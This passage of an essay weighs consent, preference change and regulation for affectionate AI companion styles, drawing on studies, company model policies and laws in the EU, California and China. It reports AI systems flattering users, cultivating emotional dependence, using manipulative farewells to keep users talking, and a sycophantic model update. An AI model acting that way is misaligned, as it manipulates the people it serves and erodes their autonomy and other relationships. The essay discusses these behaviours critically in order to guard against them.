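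These arrangements help show whether an AI changed someone, but not whether the change was good. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest judging an AI's influence by comparing it with a process most people consider fair. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions before and after reading balanced material, discussing policies in small groups and questioning experts. They then had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models about either a policy topic from the polls or travel.

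Talking with the AI about the policies moved opinions in broadly the same directions as the polls had, and talking about travel did not. But opinions spread slightly further apart after the AI conversations, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that an AI could produce the same changes by quite different means. They studied policy views rather than preferences about style, but a provider could adapt the idea by asking groups of people to discuss AI styles with good information and nobody selling them a product, then checking whether a month of use moves users the same way. If deliberation makes people want franker AIs and use makes them want more flattering ones, the provider should suspect that its product is distorting users' preferences.

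### A six-week schedule for Ana

Suppose Ana's provider had combined several of these arrangements:

- **Day 1, choice:** Ana reads the notice. She says which style she wants, what she wants it for, and which changes in herself she would welcome or object to.
- **Days 2 to 29, trial:** She uses the plain style for two weeks and the friendly style for two weeks. Half of the users get them in the opposite order.
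- **Days 30 to 43, break:** She has no personal conversations with the AI. If she needs it for work, she uses the plain style.
- **Day 44, second choice:** Before using the friendly style again, she says which style she wants and why. Only then does she see her answers from day 1, so that a wish to seem consistent doesn't influence her. She can still change her mind.

| Day 1 | Day 44 | What this suggests | What the provider should do |
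|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Friendly | She wanted the style before the AI influenced her, and still does after a break | Keep it, within the limits she set on day 1 |
| Friendly | Plain | She has learned that it doesn't suit her, or has tired of it | Switch, without making her justify it |
| Plain | Friendly | She has discovered something she likes, or the AI has cultivated a taste for it | Give her the style, but find out more before making it more intimate |
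| Plain | Plain | The trial gave her no reason to change | Leave her alone |

The best result is that the user's two answers match, but the same style name can hide a change in what she wants from it. In the original story, Ana also said yes to "Friendly" twice, but she wanted cheer the first time and company the second, so the provider has to compare her reasons as well. If she wanted cheer both times, her answers support only a cheerful AI. If she said on day 1 that she wanted company, understood the notice, and agreed to becoming more attached, her second answer confirms a permission she gave before the AI could influence it.

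When a user switches from a plain style to a friendly one, her reasons matter most. She may have expected gushing and found the AI tactful, in which case she has learned something. Or she may have got what she expected but now care less whether a human is listening. That is a change in values, and the provider should check it against what she said on day 1 about changes she would welcome. If she objected to this one, the provider can show her what she said then and ask what is different now. She still has the final say over the replies she receives.

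A provider could learn more from many users than from Ana alone. It could take 200 people who chose the plain style on day 1 and ask a random half for their second choice on day 30, with no break, and the other half after the break. In an invented example, 40 of the first 100 choose the friendly style, compared with 25 of the second 100. About 15 of the 40 would then have chosen it because of something that fades within two weeks. That could be habit or attachment, but people may also forget what they had liked. The provider still couldn't tell whether the other 25 had learned something or changed for good.

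The provider also has to count the people who refuse the break or end it early. They may be busy, but they may include the most attached users, and leaving them out would make the friendly style look easier to give up than it is.

The six-week schedule is far too much trouble for a cheerful tone, but it makes more sense for a style designed to grow more intimate. A provider could also run the schedule with a few thousand volunteers and include the results in the notice shown to everyone else. Those users would be better informed, though nobody would have checked whether their own preferences lasted.

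### What providers owe whatever the user picks

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose minimal requirements for relationships between people and AI assistants. They want to rule out inappropriate relationships and leave each person free to decide what kind, if any, she would like. They take four values from the ethics of human relationships:

- **Benefit:** There is a presumption against a relationship that never benefits the user, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
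- **Flourishing:** The relationship should leave room for personal growth, although users don't have to use an AI to improve themselves.
- **Autonomy:** Users should act on motives of their own, and their consent should meet the usual conditions.
- **Care:** Developers whose products people come to depend on should take responsibility for those people's needs.

Only the requirement of autonomy is partly a matter of consent. Under that requirement, Manzini and colleagues also say that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example through messages that make users think the AI missed them. Developers should test for dependence even when they didn't intend it. Therapists might provide a model, since their professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

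Manzini and colleagues don't say whether Ana could waive this protection by asking to become dependent, but their account suggests a reason for doubt. They use "emotional dependence" for attachment that makes it very hard or impossible to part with the technology, and they think it diminishes a person's ability to decide freely. Dependence would therefore weaken the ability Ana needs to withdraw her agreement. This gives a provider good reason to refuse to engineer dependence, but not to refuse her ordinary attachment, which Manzini and colleagues regard as unproblematic in its milder forms.

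The duty of care applies most clearly when a service ends. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who decides not to join a programme that would help her get around the city, because her AI assistant already does this. If the developer then drops the feature, she is worse off than if she had never relied on it, even if she chose freely to do so. Manzini and colleagues think developers should at least reduce the harm of such a withdrawal, and should stay out of areas where they lack the competence to meet people's needs.

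This approach is weakest in its analogy with human relationships. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may want an AI because it isn't human, and that the values they draw on come from Western traditions. A man who wants a companion with no needs of its own isn't obviously making a mistake about friendship. But the company's duties depend less on the analogy, because the company is made up of people who can deceive, exploit or abandon him.

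Kirk and colleagues approach the same problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for doing this while accounting for how a user and an AI influence each other. In addition to the conventional check of whether the AI gives Ana what she wants, a developer using this approach would ask how the relationship affects three psychological needs, which are competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging and connection). The developer might find that Ana likes every reply but has stopped making small decisions by herself.

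Each need comes with a dilemma. The AI can satisfy Ana now or challenge her for her future benefit. It can help her make decisions or start making them for her. It can keep her company or leave more room for other people. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI might sometimes add "friction by design", making its help a little harder to get so that people don't lose their skills. They don't say how to weigh one need against another, so two providers could both follow their advice and treat Ana differently. Still, their advice gives providers outcomes to measure besides her approval. One way to act on those outcomes would be to penalise induced preference shifts in training.

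AI companies have publicly accepted some of these duties. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under this section, a model should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even with someone who sees it as a companion. Neither developers nor users can override this rule. The Model Spec also has a rule against sycophancy, under which the facts a model gives shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

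Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It states that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is. Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about whether they have other sources of it.

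Anthropic's test allows more room for individual choice than OpenAI's rule, but it can fail in the same way as Ana's second yes. If a month of conversation changed what she would endorse on reflection, her new reliance could pass the test. The ban on pursuing engagement helps because it restricts how that reliance may develop.

Neither document guarantees that the models will behave as it describes. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 without testing it for sycophancy. To rely on these commitments, users need the companies to publish test results alongside them.

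### What the law requires

Some laws give force to a user's consent, others restrict providers regardless of it, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does both. Where a company relies on consent to process personal data, the person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. A similar right over relational styles would help Ana, but this one covers only her data, and a company can often rely on another legal ground, such as needing the data to provide the service. Withdrawal also affects only future use of her chats, and no law can restore the preferences she had on day 1.

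The EU's AI Act addresses influence more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with no exception for users who agreed. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might well cover an AI companion that pressed a user into emptying her savings. It almost certainly doesn't cover a friendly style that slightly lowers users' satisfaction with their friends, even if millions of people are affected.

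California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could cover a general-purpose assistant that someone drifts into a romance with. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder to take a break at least once every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

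According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law omits this rule, which would have applied to adults like Ana and came closest to addressing the process that might change her wants.

California has since added protections for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law, which OpenAI supported, provides for time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

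China has the broadest rules. Its measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham &amp; Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and may not keep her talking, which forbids the manipulative farewells that some companion apps use. Consent matters mainly for data, since providers need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from her conversations.

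| Law | What depends on the user's consent | What holds whatever an adult agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processing of data where the company relies on consent, which she can withdraw | Fair processing for stated purposes |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Nothing | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |
| California, SB 243 | Nothing | Disclosure where people would be misled, and a self-harm protocol |
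| China's measures | Training on sensitive data and most sharing with third parties | No induced dependence, no obstructed exit, and reminders about long use |

The Chinese rules are the only ones of these that expressly forbid cultivating dependence in adults, but they are vague. "Excessively" catering to someone could mean lying to her about her talents or just being nice when she is upset. The highest fine, about US$30,000, is small for a large company, though regulators can also order it to stop providing the service. The rules also exclude work assistants and other services without ongoing emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether they apply when someone goes to an assistant for help with job applications and ends up in a romantic relationship with it.

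Reminders about long use wouldn't help Ana. California's come after three hours and only for known minors, and China's come after two consecutive hours, but in the four-week trial, five to ten minutes a day were enough to affect people. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), one Chinese expert recommends reminding users that the companion is a machine when they begin to confuse virtual relationships with real ones. That could help those users, but many users already know that they are talking to a machine.

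### The objection from paternalism

Safeguards such as a trial period and a two-week break may seem condescending. Adults choose partners their friends dislike, join strict religious orders and spend their savings on boats without having to complete either one first. If a woman wants an affectionate AI companion, knows what it is and enjoys her evenings with it, it is hard to see why her choice needs more supervision than theirs. Overriding it would deny her the right to run her own life.

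Doubts about where her preference came from make the insult worse. She says that she is happy, and an expert replies that the product made her say so. She can't rebut this, because anything she says could be attributed to the same influence. People have long used much the same reasoning to dismiss the wishes of those whose lives they found strange. The suspicion is also applied unequally, since nobody proposes a break for the man who has used a brisk, impersonal AI for a year, although it may have changed him too.

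Regulation can harm people who have few alternatives. A rule that makes Marek's companion colder doesn't provide him with a friend. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began withdrawing user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen apps shortly before China's rules took effect. Users lost the characters they had made even though the rules don't ban companions for adults. A cautious company may find it simpler to remove a feature than to work out how much catering is excessive.

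Protecting children can restrict adults too. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators under SB 1119 must determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. An adult may have to either prove her age to a company that also holds her intimate conversations or accept a product made safe for a 13-year-old.

This objection is strong against banning close AI companions for adults or secretly making them colder, but much weaker against rules about how providers behave. Ana can still have an affectionate AI if the provider is forbidden to lie about what the style does, make the AI plead when she leaves, or reward it in training for keeping her online. Such rules restrict the provider while leaving Ana nearly all of her options. They may even strengthen her final say by making it easier for her to leave.

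A defender of companions could answer that "nearly all" leaves out some people who would lose something real. Some people want a companion that sulks or says it missed them, just as some people enjoy sad films. A flat ban on such lines would stop an adult from getting a performance she knowingly asked for. The best solution is to distinguish between a script she requests and a tactic the provider adds to keep her talking. If she writes a jealous character and can switch the jealousy off from outside the conversation, she controls the performance. The provider shouldn't make jealousy the default, or increase it because jealous characters hold people's attention. This distinction will be hard to enforce, since a provider could offer a "jealous" preset and promote it heavily.

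Notices and delays are also easier to defend than bans. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross. Telling Ana that the friendly style may change what she wants is like warning this man, but interrupting her every evening to repeat the warning is not, because she has already heard it and decided.

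Mill's example fits less well when the danger is a change in what the person wants. The man would object to drowning both before and after he fell into the river, but Ana may end up pleased with a change she would have refused on day 1. That is a reason to ask her early and let her set limits, but it doesn't entitle anyone to take over the decision later, when she has heard the warning, seen her own note and still wants the companion.

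The objection is also about Ana's own life, but a provider's use of her approval affects other people. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on users who want validation can make a model less frank with everyone. The provider can respect Ana's choice by giving her the style she wants, and she loses nothing if it doesn't train the next model on her approval.

Marek remains the hardest case, because a provider can follow all these rules and still profit from his having nobody else. Making his AI worse would not help him. The provider could let the AI mention a night-shift football team when he says he misses playing, and not count it as a failure if he then talks to the AI less.
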